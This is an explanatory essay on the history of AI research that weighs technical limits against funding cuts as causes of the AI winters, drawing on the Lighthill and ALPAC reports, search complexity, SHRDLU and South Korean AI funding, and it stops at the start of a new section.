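# Did technical limits or funding shocks cause the AI winters?

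## The two AI winters and the dispute over their causes

An AI winter is a lasting fall in funding for, and confidence in, artificial intelligence research or business. Most histories count two since the field took its name at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, the first from about 1974 to 1980 and the second from about 1987 into the 1990s. The phrase came into use after the first winter and appears in McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues' *The Dark Ages of AI* (1985), the transcript of a panel at a 1984 AI conference.

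Historians and AI researchers disagree about the causes. Some argue that the methods of the day had reached limits that more money could not overcome. The dominant approach in both periods was symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols using hand-written rules and logic, and these programs coped badly with problems larger or messier than those in demonstrations. Others argue that the winters were caused by a loss of funding, which resulted from laws, reports, agency decisions and falling hardware prices. A third view combines the two, holding that researchers promised sponsors more than the methods could deliver and the sponsors eventually lost patience. The historian Thomas Haigh argues in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023) that the first winter never happened.

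### When the winters were

Many summaries, including *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2018), date the AI winters to 1974–1980 and 1987–1993, but other writers give considerably different dates. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) compared several histories and found no agreement even about the 1970s. Some start the winter near 1973. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in a widely used textbook, date "a dose of reality" to 1966–1973, so their bad years end about when the winter begins in other accounts. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher and historian of the field, called roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes" and thought that the promise of applications had kept overall funding up.

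Sources are less clear about when the second winter ended than about when it began. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, dates it from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, puts the low point in 1996 and the thaw in 1997, when IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Haigh, in a follow-up column in Communications of the ACM, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, describes a slump of two decades. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web and Software Agents*, converted sixteen charts of AI's history from papers, blogs and talks to one scale from −10 (coldest) to +10 (hottest), and found 1995 to 2010 on the cold side. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives the earliest end date of these sources, with the winter starting around the middle of the 1980s and over by the end of the decade.

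Writers date the second winter differently partly because they measure different things: budgets, company failures, the public mood, or how often a phrase appears in books. Judged by funding alone, the mid-1980s are too early a start for the United States. Federal spending on AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, according to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of government support for computing. Even 1987 fits company failures better than government funding. The federal total still grew between 1987 and 1988, although the Defense Department's research agency cut its spending on basic AI research from $44 million to $36 million.

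Definitions can also settle the question of cause before anyone looks at the evidence. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen define a winter as a period of reduced funding, interest and progress, typically after unmet expectations or technological limitations. Because this definition requires reduced progress, a field that lost its funding while its methods were still improving would not have had a winter. *The Prospect of an AI Winter*, a forecasting essay, defines one as a fall of at least 50 per cent in yearly global AI investment. That leaves the cause open, but applying it to the 1970s would require worldwide investment figures, which the histories above do not give.

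### Who paid

Before 1980, a great deal of the field's money came from ARPA, the Defense Department agency that became DARPA in the early 1970s. The earliest funding came from elsewhere. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the Dartmouth workshop, and the Air Force and the Office of Naval Research paid for most of the early work of Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who wrote some of the first AI programs. The scale of funding changed in 1962, when ARPA set up an office for information processing. The National Research Council found that ARPA provided the bulk of American support for AI from the 1960s through the 1990s.

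ARPA's money went mainly to MIT and Stanford, and by the 1970s also to Carnegie Mellon University. It came with few conditions. One MIT project, on sharing a computer among many users, spent about a third of its $2.3 million yearly budget on AI with hardly any specific objectives. In Britain, the Science Research Council (SRC) funded university science, and Donald Michie ran the country's most important AI laboratory at Edinburgh. Haigh thinks these arrangements left the field unusually exposed. A handful of laboratories did most of the early work, they needed large, expensive computers, and for decades they produced little that a company would want to buy.

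In the 1980s companies joined governments in funding AI. IBM, General Electric, General Motors and others built expert systems, programs that apply the rules of human specialists to a narrow task, for their own use. Senator puts typical estimates of the investment at around $1 billion for 1985 alone. Governments raised their spending too. Japan planned $500 million for its Fifth Generation computer project, and DARPA committed $1 billion over ten years to Strategic Computing, a programme to build machine intelligence for military use. About 60 per cent of the Strategic Computing money was for industry, and the programme also attracted venture capital. The private sponsors were therefore not fully independent of DARPA, which makes the causes of the second winter harder to separate.

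### Timeline, 1966–1993

- 1966: ALPAC, a US government scientific committee, reports unfavourably on machine translation.
- 1969: Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert publish *Perceptrons*, on the limits of simple neural networks.
- 1969: The US Congress passes the Mansfield Amendment, which restricts the research that the Defense Department may support.
- 1971: ARPA begins its Speech Understanding Research programme.
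- 1973: James Lighthill's sceptical survey of AI, written for the SRC, appears in Britain.
- 1976: The speech programme ends without a successor.
- 1981: Japan announces the Fifth Generation project.
- 1983: DARPA announces Strategic Computing.
- 1984: AI researchers hold the "Dark Ages of AI" panel.
- 1987: The market collapses for Lisp machines, workstations built to run the main language of American AI research.
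- 1987: DARPA abandons its autonomous land vehicle.
- 1993: Strategic Computing ends, by the dates in Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002).

### Ceilings and shocks, weaknesses and triggers

A technical ceiling is a limit in a method that more money or faster machines do little to overcome. For example, a program that plans by searching through possible moves, with ten options at every step, must check 10ⁿ sequences to plan *n* steps ahead. A computer a thousand times faster lets it plan only three steps further. AI researchers call this growth in the number of sequences combinatorial explosion, and it is one of the limits people most often blame for the first winter.

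Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026), in *The Mathematics of AI Winters*, offer a more formal version. For a class of AI systems *A* and a class of tasks *T*, they define a barrier as three constraints, B(*A*, *T*) = (R, C, S). R limits which functions the systems can represent. C, the computational constraint, applies when training or search is intractable in the worst case or takes impractically long. S, the statistical constraint, applies when guaranteeing what the systems have learned would require unrealistic amounts of data. An approach is in a "winter regime" if at least two of these constraints bind at once under realistic budgets of data and computing power. They stipulate two constraints rather than one, and they acknowledge that the definition fixes a vocabulary but no thresholds. They also treat such barriers as necessary but not sufficient for the winters.

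A funding shock is a loss of money caused by something other than the method's performance, such as a law, a change in agency policy or a market collapse. A cut made because the results were poor is not a shock in this sense, even if it is sudden. In practice motives mix, because an agency that already wants to save money can usually find some disappointing results to cite.

Markets can also cause the loss by themselves. In the model of *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026), demand recovers quickly after a bust and investors race to meet it, which leads to another, generally larger bust. The paper also attributes the historical winters partly to deeper crises in the field's ideas, so its model supplements the ceiling account.

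A mathematical limit holds in every year, so it cannot by itself explain why AI lost its funding in 1974 and not in 1968. Explaining the timing requires both a trigger, the event that set off the decline, and an underlying weakness, the condition that left the field unable to withstand it.

The weaknesses behind the AI winters were often technical and the triggers often financial, but a trigger can also be technical, such as a failed demonstration, and a weakness can be financial, such as dependence on a single sponsor. The same funding cut can even be a trigger at first and a source of weakness later. *NLP Meets the World* (2025) reports the computer scientist James Hendler's view that a fall in American government funding in the 1970s was one of three conditions behind the winter of the 1980s. If Hendler is right, the loss of funding in the 1970s was still harming the field in the 1980s,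 during a boom that looked healthy.

### Four tests

Histories disagree about whether AI funding fell in the early 1970s, and if it didn't, there is no funding winter to explain. Garvey writes that ARPA began to cut AI funding as the decade opened. The National Research Council found that after 1969 the flow of money to MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon did not "cease or even diminish much", although ARPA increasingly demanded reports and tangible results. The Council's finding is not conclusive, because it worked mostly from published accounts and interviews and made little use of agency records. The answer also depends on whose funding is counted, since a field can grow while its most famous laboratories shrink.

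If sponsors withdrew funding while results were still improving, that points to a funding shock. A cut after poor results fits a technical limit, but it fits overpromising just as well, because results disappoint only against what somebody expected. And if effects can take ten years to arrive, as Hendler's argument implies, the order of events is weaker evidence than it seems.

The closest thing to an experiment is to check whether the same methods did better where funding continued. When ARPA ended its speech programme, IBM and other companies kept investing, and the National Research Council credits them with important contributions to continuous speech recognition. Haigh notes that in South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, while American interest was collapsing. The South Korean case is limited evidence, because researchers can publish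 more without their methods improving.

Finally, it matters whether the abandoned work later succeeded, and whether it did so with the old method or a new one. Success with the old method on cheaper, faster machines would be strong evidence against a technical limit, since faster hardware is not supposed to overcome such a limit. Success with a new method suggests that the old one was stuck. But finding a new method takes funding, so a funding cut may have made a real technical limit last longer. The two accounts are probably hardest to separate on this point.

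Speech recognition shows how hard it can be to decide between the two causes. The leading commercial dictation program of the late 1990s, from Dragon Systems, descended directly from work in ARPA's programme. Yet the company's founders had relied on statistics about which sounds and words tend to follow one another, at a time when most speech researchers were trying to supply their programs with context and rules of English. The research came back, but through what had been a minority method.

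### Why forecasters care

Muehlhauser studied past AI predictions because people often infer from them that the field has repeatedly oversold itself and that today's projections are probably too optimistic too. How much the winters support that inference depends on what caused them. If technical limits ended the earlier booms, a boom should end when its method stalls, so forecasters should watch whether the method is still improving. While it is, the old winters give little reason to expect a new one. If funding shocks ended the earlier booms, a boom can stop while its method is still improving, so forecasters have to know who is paying, for how long, and what might make them stop.

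Forecasts do not always consider both technical limits and funding shocks. Senator lists three ways in which a boom can end: disillusionment, when results fall short of inflated expectations; realism, a slow deflation to a sensible level; and "explosion", when the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world. All three depend on how the technology performs relative to expectations. The list omits the case where a technology performs well but loses its funding anyway, although Senator separately imagines a disaster that brings heavy regulation and dries up research funding.

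*The Prospect of an AI Winter* gives a 5 per cent probability that yearly investment in AI will halve by 2030, whatever the cause. The essay responds to a more pessimistic forecaster, William Eden, who expects a winter because AI systems are too unreliable and inscrutable, will not get much better, or will not make enough profit. Poor profits could cause a winter even if AI had not reached a technical limit.

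The two explanations also call for different remedies. *Toward a new AI winter?* suggests that public money for basic research during downturns could steady the field. Such money would keep good work alive after a funding shock, but if the field had reached a technical limit, it would help only if it went to people trying other approaches.

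## The case that the methods had reached their limits

The argument for a technical limit is easiest to defend for the search and logic programs of the 1960s and 1970s. A search program starts from a description of a situation, such as a chess position or a set of axioms, and lists every permitted step. It then lists every step that could follow each of those, forming a branching tree of possible sequences, until it reaches its goal or runs out of time. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that searching such trees was still the central mechanism of AI around 1970, when MIT's researchers were building their most admired programs.

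### What a faster computer buys

Suppose the program has *b* choices at every step. There are *b* sequences one step long, *b*² sequences two steps long, and *b*ᵈ sequences *d* steps long. A computer that can examine *N* sequences in the time available therefore reaches the depth at which *b*ᵈ = *N*, which is

*d* = log *N* / log *b*.

A computer *k* times faster examines *kN* sequences, so its depth is

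log(*kN*) / log *b* = log *N* / log *b* + log *k* / log *b*.

If a program searches every one of *b* options at each step, a computer *k* times faster lets it look only log *k* / log *b* steps further ahead in the same time, however far ahead it could already look.

The three extra steps in the earlier example come from log 1,000 / log 10 = 3. In chess, a player typically has about 35 legal moves, so the same speed-up adds only log 1,000 / log 35, or about 1.9 steps, which is roughly one more move for each player.

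| Choices at each step | Sequences ten steps long | Extra steps from a computer 1,000 times faster | Extra steps from a computer 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,024 | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 35 | about 2.8 × 10¹⁵ | 1.9 | 3.9 |

If computers double in speed every two years, they become a thousand times faster in about twenty years. That gain would let a chess program that examines every line search only one more move by each side.

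Giving a program more knowledge can make problems harder for it to solve. A theorem-proving program combines statements it has into new ones. It can form 4,950 pairs from 100 statements and 499,500 from 1,000, so ten times the knowledge means about a hundred times as many combinations to try at the first step. The program can then combine each conclusion with the other statements, which adds more combinations at later steps.

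The best-known statement of this argument is in Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973), which prints Lighthill's survey for the SRC together with several responses. Lighthill, an applied mathematician, argued that one general cause of the field's disappointments was researchers' failure to recognise what the combinatorial explosion implied. Theorem proving was the clearest case. Logicians had shown that every valid statement of a basic system of logic has a proof, so a program that generates proofs in order must eventually find a proof of any valid statement. This caused a great deal of optimism in the 1950s and early 1960s. By 1972, according to Lighthill, the people most involved were stressing that the explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". Lighthill was an outsider who had spent two months on the subject, so the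 fact that specialists had reached this view on their own gives his argument some support.

### Problems that are hard for any method

The arithmetic above applies to solving a problem by trying the possibilities. In 1971 and 1972 the computer scientists Stephen Cook and Richard Karp gave reasons to doubt that a clever programmer could find another way.

They studied problems whose answers are easy to check even when they are hard to find. One is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to the statements in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. A proposed assignment is quick to check, but *n* statements have 2ⁿ possible assignments. For 300 statements, that is about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

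Cook showed that a fast method for satisfiability would give a fast method for every problem whose answers are easy to check. Karp showed that the same is true of many familiar problems, including packing and job scheduling. Satisfiability and the problems on Karp's list are called NP-complete. A method is "fast" here if the time it needs grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*² or *n*³, rather than exponentially. Nobody had a fast method for any of these problems. It now looked unlikely that one existed, since a fast method for one problem would give fast methods for all of them, though Cook and Karp did not prove that it was impossible.

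Michael Wooldridge, an AI researcher whom Haigh quotes in Communications of the ACM, writes that AI researchers then applied this theory to problem solving, game playing, planning, learning and reasoning, and that the key problems in every area seemed to be "NP-complete (or worse)". On the view that the methods had reached their limits, this meant the difficulty lay in the tasks rather than in the programs. A laboratory with twice the budget could have hired more people to look for a fast general method, but probably no such method existed. Haigh concludes that the results ended hopes of an ingenious breakthrough and left the field with methods that worked only in some cases.

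Haigh also compares AI with computer graphics, databases and scientific computation. Forecasts for those fields in the same years were overoptimistic too, but engineers eventually met and surpassed them. ARPA had also funded graphics researchers and given them much the same freedom, so it is hard to blame the agency for the difference. However, nobody in databases was promising to reproduce human thought.

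### How SHRDLU hid the difficulty

Demonstrations from the same period gave a much more hopeful impression, largely because they took place in microworlds, simulated settings with very few objects and actions. The most famous was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT for his 1971 thesis. It simulated a table of coloured blocks and pyramids and a robot arm that could stack them. The user typed commands and questions in English. SHRDLU could work out what a pronoun referred to, point out an ambiguous question and explain its earlier actions. It could also answer questions such as whether anything on the table was bigger than every pyramid but narrower than whatever supported it.

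The small world made this possible. When five blocks stand separately on a table, the arm has 20 ways to put one block on another. There are at most 8,000 sequences of three such moves, and a program can try them all. With 100 objects, there are 9,900 possible first moves and nearly a trillion three-move sequences. Language has the same problem, because each extra object or action adds possible meanings to a sentence that the program must rule out.

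Lighthill admired the thesis but did not accept it as a sign of future progress. A large computer and very sophisticated programming had been just enough for a slow conversation about a table top. The table top was also small enough that the program could resolve ambiguities by ordinary theorem proving. Lighthill wrote that any extension to a much wider world "would be opposed violently by the combinatorial explosion".

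In *Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd* (1991), Winograd described a more ordinary weakness of SHRDLU. He said that he had worked through the published conversation line by line, and that the program would probably answer questions close in form and content to the ones in it. But he had never tried to make SHRDLU into something other people could use, because the pressure was to produce a demonstration.

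This damages SHRDLU's reputation, but it only partly supports the view that the methods had reached their limits. The combinatorial explosion sets in as the world gets bigger, but SHRDLU was unreliable even in its small world. Some of that unreliability may have come from unfinished engineering, which more time and money could have fixed. The demonstration therefore misled people by making the program look more finished than it was, and by making the step from a table top to the everyday world look like more of the same work.

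Winograd came to think that the more serious limit was how programs represent the world. In an essay reprinted in *Mind <> Computer* (1995), a special issue of Informatica on the foundations of AI, he says that rule-based programs are brittle because they need terms with fixed meanings, while people interpret words according to the situation. If a doctor asks a nurse whether a patient is eating, the question may be about this minute, about the past day (if the patient has anorexia), or about taking any food by mouth (after surgery). A programmer can write a separate rule for each case, but the new rules also contain terms that depend on context. Winograd says the problem is not "simply one of scale or computational complexity", since computers can handle millions of elements.

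In the same issue, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and Stuart Dreyfus, both at Berkeley, apply a similar argument to microworlds. Researchers had hoped to make microworlds gradually more realistic and then combine them. The Dreyfuses reply that real domains, such as business or the theatre, can be understood only against a background of common sense that everyone in them already has. The microworlds left this background out, so combining them would not supply it.

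If Winograd and the Dreyfuses are right, symbolic AI had a second limit that faster search would not have raised. Their argument rests on philosophy and a record of failed attempts rather than a formula, and such a record is less conclusive than the arithmetic of search.

### Heuristics and typical cases

John McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's AI laboratory, objected in 1974 that Lighthill had treated the combinatorial explosion as a recent discovery, when AI researchers had recognised it from the beginning. Their standard word for a device that reduces the explosion was "heuristic", normally a rule of thumb about which possibilities to examine and which to ignore. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who mostly agreed with Lighthill, gave an everyday example in Lighthill and colleagues. Someone travelling from Cambridge to Edinburgh can follow the rule of going to London first,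 which is not always right but saves looking at every road in England.

The more such devices reduce *b*, the more they help. Chess programmers had a particularly good one, alpha–beta pruning, which drops a move as soon as the program finds a reply that makes it worse than a move already examined. This doesn't change the program's final choice. At best, it cuts the number of positions from about *b*ᵈ to about *b*^(*d*/2), as if the player had 6 moves to choose from instead of 35. The program can then look twice as far ahead in the same time. But the growth is still exponential, and a thousandfold speed-up adds about four steps instead of two.

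To escape the combinatorial explosion entirely, a program would need guidance so good that it almost never searched in the wrong place. In the early 1970s, people had to supply that guidance separately for each subject. Lighthill stressed that the programs that worked, such as DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of chemical compounds, were those whose builders had put in extensive, detailed knowledge about one problem, while general-purpose programs had always disappointed.

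Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex who defended the field, thought it irrelevant that people supplied the heuristics, because one aim of the research was to learn how to express and use them. He agreed that nobody knew how to make a program find its own heuristics, but he saw no proof that it was impossible and believed progress was speeding up. Lighthill doubted that heuristics could ever cope with a very large store of knowledge, which Sutherland considered almost an act of faith.

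McCarthy and Sutherland were right that Lighthill had not proved anything about the future of heuristics, but they were less successful in showing that the methods of 1973 could go much further. McCarthy conceded that some researchers had been briefly overoptimistic about general heuristics for theorem proving. He also reported that most researchers in the field thought they needed better ways to represent knowledge before programs could make much progress in acquiring it themselves, which is fairly close to saying that the existing methods had stalled.

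NP-completeness is also weaker evidence than it appears, because it concerns the worst case. If a problem is NP-complete, then (assuming the usual conjecture that P ≠ NP) every fast method must fail on some examples. NP-completeness does not show how common those examples are or whether they arise in practice. A program that tries every assignment cannot solve a satisfiability problem with 300 statements in any practical time, but engineers who check chip designs now routinely solve ones with many thousands, because their problems have a structure that a good program can exploit.

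AI researchers also did not usually need perfect answers. Simon's own theory of decision-making, which Winograd describes in Informatica, was about finding a good enough solution with limited resources. A delivery firm can save money with a route 5 per cent longer than the best one. For some problems even a good approximation is provably hard to find, but NP-completeness alone does not imply this. As an explanation of the winter, NP-completeness shows why a single general method was unlikely to arrive, but not that useful programs were out of reach.

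The pessimists were wrong about chess, and to some extent so was McCarthy. In 1972 the best programs played like experienced amateurs, and Lighthill called the results discouraging after some twenty-five years of work. McCarthy thought the programs could improve, but expected master-level play to require more than better tree search, in particular the ability to recognise patterns of position and play. Yet Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, was a tree-search program with an evaluation function built largely by hand, running on specially designed chips. With alpha–beta pruning at its best, a millionfold speed-up lets a program search nearly eight steps deeper, and that sort of gain was enough in chess.

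Chess therefore counts against the claim that the methods had reached their limits, if the test is whether the old method later succeeded on faster machines. But chess was probably the most favourable case, because the board has a fixed size, the rules are exact, and a program does not need common sense to know how a bishop moves.

### One method or the whole field

Limits on symbolic search do not establish limits on artificial intelligence as a whole, because researchers had a rival approach from the start. In this approach, a network of simple units learns from examples by adjusting the strength of its connections. Frank Rosenblatt built early versions, called perceptrons, in the 1950s. The theorems in Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* showed that networks with a single layer of adjustable connections could not do certain simple tasks, such as telling whether the number of lit points in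 an image is odd or even, without an impractically large number of units. As the Dreyfuses point out in *Informatica*, the theorems did not cover networks with more layers. Minsky and Papert offered only an intuition that extending the idea to those networks would be "sterile".

The Dreyfuses argue that exponential growth threatened both the network and symbolic approaches as problems became more complex. Yet by 1970 the network researchers were down to a few underfunded projects, while the symbolic researchers controlled the field's money, journals and graduate programmes. A limit that both approaches shared cannot by itself explain why one lost its support years before the other. The Dreyfuses attribute the difference mainly to philosophical prejudice, but they also note that Minsky and Papert's laboratory was competing with the perceptron projects for funds.

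The timing fits the ceiling account better within symbolic AI. If a ceiling caused the first winter, researchers should have noticed they were stuck before they lost their funding. According to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, insiders agree in their histories that the field shifted its emphasis during the late 1960s and 1970s from powerful general reasoning to better ways of representing knowledge. The shift began while ARPA was still generous, so budget cuts are unlikely to have started it.

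The ceiling account also implies that faster computers alone should not have revived general problem solving, and that the field should have recovered by changing its methods. This is roughly what happened. The boom of the 1980s came from expert systems, which relied on detailed knowledge of narrow subjects, as Lighthill's reading of the evidence would have suggested. The revival of the 2010s came from neural networks with many layers.

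But researchers had been working on neural networks since the 1950s, and had lost most of their support before anyone had properly explored networks with several layers. Haigh notes that the work behind the 2010s revival began in the 1980s under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition, because "AI" had come to mean the symbolic approach. So the later history supports the claim that symbolic search had reached its limits, but for neural networks it is at least as consistent with researchers losing funding too early.

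Even for symbolic AI, technical limits do not explain a sudden loss of funding. Lighthill predicted that general-purpose AI would lose its prestige and then its funding if it kept failing, but he expected this to happen over about twenty-five years, at a slow but increasing rate, as the useful parts of the field moved into engineering and psychology. If laboratories lost their funding within a year or two, someone must have decided to cut it.

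## The case that sponsors and markets ended the booms

According to the funding account, cuts could hurt AI so badly because very few people controlled its funding. Haigh suggests in Communications of the ACM that the lack of products to sell was perhaps a more important weakness than the small number of laboratories or the cost of their computers. Companies therefore had little reason to pay for AI.

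That left the government, mainly ARPA, to fund AI. Haigh repeats an estimate that ARPA spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian agency for university science, made few grants for computing research in those years.

The arrangements were also informal. MIT's AI project began in 1957 with a spoken agreement, according to the National Research Council. Jerome Wiesner, who ran a military-funded electronics laboratory there, gave McCarthy and Minsky a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch. In return, they supervised some of the laboratory's graduate students. ARPA later funded research in much the same way, with larger sums and no formal competition. J.C.R. Licklider, the first director of its computing office, had taught at MIT and funded it generously. He then went back to MIT to run the ARPA-funded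 project that included Minsky's group, and later returned to ARPA for a second term.

Letting individual officials decide funding was quick, and it let researchers follow ideas that a review panel might have rejected. But a laboratory could lose its money because one official left or lost interest.

Sponsors often funded AI for reasons that had little to do with how well its methods worked. Haigh writes that fear of the Soviet Union had brought AI public money in earlier decades, and that fear of Japan did so in the 1980s. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford researcher who did most to promote expert systems, warned that without massive public investment Japan would overtake the United States in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles. Funding motivated by a rival can be cut when the rival looks weaker, regardless of what the programs can do by then. Company funding was not necessarily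 steadier. Senator notes that commercial potential drives AI booms, but that the busts reduce research funding as well as investment.

American agencies had already cut computer projects for reasons unrelated to the machines. In 1950 the National Bureau of Standards completed the country's first working stored-program electronic computer. A few years later the Bureau lost much of its research funding amid arguments over science policy and a controversy about battery additives. According to the National Research Council, it also lost its momentum in computing.

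The Office of Naval Research planned to cut the yearly budget of MIT's Whirlwind computer from $1.15 million to $250,000 in 1951, when the Defense Department was centralising computer research. The project's estimated cost had more than tripled, so this was not purely a funding shock. Whirlwind survived because the Air Force wanted it for air defence. Computing as a whole kept growing through both episodes because a project that lost one sponsor could look for another, whereas AI researchers had fewer alternative sponsors.

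### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

The earliest large cut was in machine translation. From the mid-1950s, the Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the NSF paid for programs to translate foreign documents, especially Russian scientific papers. In 1963 they asked the National Academy of Sciences to form an advisory committee, which first met in April 1964 under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories.

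The committee that wrote ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) also included the psychologist John Carroll, the linguist Eric Hamp, the computer scientist Alan Perlis, and David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, who had both worked on machine translation. Another linguist, Charles Hockett, resigned early. Hutchins (1996) writes in *ALPAC* that Hays and Oettinger had become disillusioned with machine translation. No member was an active machine translation researcher, although the committee heard evidence from several.

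It first concluded that the government did not need more translation. Federal agencies spent about $13 million a year on translation. One of their suppliers, the Joint Publications Research Service, had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. Scientists could also learn to read Russian papers in their own fields in 200 hours or less.

The committee then compared human translators with the Air Force's translation machine, which handled about 100,000 Russian words a day. Translators had to correct its output before anyone used it, a step called post-editing.

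| Source of translation | Cost per 1,000 words | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force machine, with post-editing | $36 | 109 days on average |
| Outside contractors for the Air Force | $33 | usually 65 days, plus 1.3 days per 1,000 words |
| Joint Publications Research Service | $16 | 15 days guaranteed for 50 pages |

The Air Force's own staff translators cost $40, slightly more than the machine's $36. But the $36 left out overheads and the cost of the equipment, while the $16 included overheads. The $16 was for 1,000 words of English and the Air Force prices were for 1,000 words of Russian, which makes the gap between them look a little wider than it was. Most of the delay came from waiting for post-editors, and then for staff to combine the text with its figures and equations, rather than from the computer. Post-editing and assembly accounted for over 70 per cent of the cost.

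The committee judged accuracy partly by a reading test from the American Institutes for Research. People who read uncorrected machine translations of physics papers were 10 per cent less accurate and 21 per cent slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. Post-editing reduced the loss of comprehension to 13 per cent in physics, but only to 23 per cent in the earth sciences.

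Ambiguous words caused some of the trouble. One program printed every possible translation of a word and left the choice to the reader. It rendered part of a sentence about space biology as "there is/there are/is/eat basis to hope", because the Russian for "there is" can also mean "to eat". The committee observed that sentences from a 1954 demonstration by Georgetown University and IBM were easier to read than the output of ten years later. Like SHRDLU, the demonstration had used a small vocabulary and carefully chosen material.

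ALPAC recommended spending in two areas. The first was computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, which it wanted agencies to support as a science rather than for any practical translation it might produce. The second was improving translation, including faster work by human translators, better ways to measure quality, and machine aids such as automatic glossaries. In a German trial, translators without such a glossary took 66 per cent longer on average than those with one.

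Before publication, some reviewers feared that agencies would read the report as a reason to stop paying for computational linguistics too, so Pierce added a proposal that the NSF spend $2.5 million to $3 million a year on the field at four or five centres.

### What the agencies cut

The committee estimated that the government had spent about $20 million on machine translation over ten years. Hutchins thinks $12 million to $13 million is more accurate, because the committee's total included linguistic research with little connection to translation and probably a lot of computer equipment.

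Some of the funding had gone before the ALPAC report appeared. Nelson (1967) wrote in Science that the agencies had been growing more pessimistic and cutting their funding for four or five years. The spending records in the report are more mixed. The Air Force, the largest sponsor, cut its yearly spending from $1.5 million in 1959 to $561,000 in 1962. It spent $2 million in 1964, when its translation machine came into full operation, and $680,000 in 1965. The NSF's grants, meanwhile, rose from a total of about $650,000 for 1961 to $1.5 million for 1964.

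After 1966 the decline was much more widespread. Troike (1976), in *The Future of MT*, describes the "virtual elimination" of government support for machine translation research, and Hutchins says that substantial American funding ended for about twenty years. Neither gives yearly sums. A few projects lasted longer, at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. Others had finished before the committee reported, including Georgetown's, which Hutchins says received no funding after 1963.

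### Was it a funding shock?

The poor results in machine translation count against calling the cut a funding shock. Victor Yngve, who led MIT's project and wanted to continue it, wrote in 1964 that the work had come up against "a semantic barrier", and that programs would translate adequately only when they could understand the text. Even Troike, who directed the Center for Applied Linguistics and wanted funding restored for a new effort, thought the cut was "timely". He did not think the committee's conclusion was strictly justified, but he believed the existing programs had largely exhausted what the computers and linguistics of the day made possible.

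Some users, however, were satisfied. Nelson reported that 16 to 20 scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory regularly used uncorrected machine translations. These were no cheaper than human translations, but they arrived much sooner. The scientists had chosen to use the service, so their satisfaction does not show that most scientists would have liked it. It does suggest that the committee set a high standard when it defined machine translation as useful text produced without human editing.

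Hutchins also finds some of the committee's comparisons unfair. Two of the four programs whose output appeared in the report were still prototypes. In the committee's trial of post-editing, eight translators found the work harder than ordinary translation, eight found it easier and six found it about the same, but the main text of the report quoted only one translator, who was unhappy with the work. Hutchins still thinks the committee was right to be sceptical about quality.

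Part of the committee's case, however, rested on demand rather than quality. It said its attitude might have been different if there had been a pressing need, and it could not see why agencies should spend heavily to mechanise an industry with fewer than 5,000 workers. The committee considered only one customer, the US government, and essentially one language. As Hutchins points out, it left out what businesses in a growing world economy might want.

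The agencies also seem to have cut more than the committee advised. The committee wanted less money for short-term translation projects, but its recommendations for linguistics explicitly included experiments in translation. ALPAC's technical verdict therefore looks reasonable, but the cut it led to looks unreasonably large. The funding account explains the size of the cut fairly well, since three agencies had paid for almost all the work and jointly commissioned one report on it.

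Later events do not settle the matter. Slocum (1985) writes that private companies kept developing and selling programs based on the mid-1960s technology that ALPAC had condemned, so the old method had some commercial value. But good general-purpose translation came much later, from a different method in which programs learn from enormous collections of text.

### The South Korean comparison

A method's limits should be the same in every country, so if AI grew in South Korea while it shrank in the United States, that would favour the funding account. Haigh claims that this happened, relying on Shin's *Hangul and the “Spring” of Artificial Intelligence Research in South Korea* (2018).

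Shin's figures only weakly support the claim. Shin counted South Korean books and articles from 1981 to 2000 with the keywords "brain", "neuro" or "artificial intelligence", and charts the counts without stating totals. Both generally increased, though the number of books sometimes fell sharply. The first two keywords would also match many medical publications. Shin says that both government and industry paid for AI research, but gives no sums. One of the few definite numbers is that speakers from twenty countries presented 300 papers at a 1994 conference on neural computing, but this does not measure Korean spending.

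South Korea's military government, which took power in 1980, promoted computing partly to strengthen its legitimacy. In 1985, several researchers returned from the United States and helped found an AI association. Its chairman, Kim Jin-Hyung, warned members against exaggerated reports of success. The researchers wanted ordinary Koreans to be able to use computers without English or a keyboard, so they worked on reading handwritten Korean. The Korean alphabet, Hangul, combines 14 consonants and 10 vowels into characters, many of which look alike. Researchers increasingly used neural networks to tell them apart.

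South Korean researchers put much of their effort into a different method, so the country did not keep funding the methods that Americans were abandoning. That was a sensible choice if the ceiling account is right. The researchers were also starting from very little, since the country had only begun to produce computers in the early 1980s, so some growth was likely anyway. The comparison shows that national politics can start a boom during a slump elsewhere, but it is weak evidence on whether expert systems deserved more money.

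Machine translation allows a somewhat closer comparison, because researchers abroad were working on the same problem. According to Hutchins, progress continued in Europe and Japan while American research was neglected. If so, the American cuts probably kept the country from making some progress that was technically possible.

### Whether sponsors drop research that works

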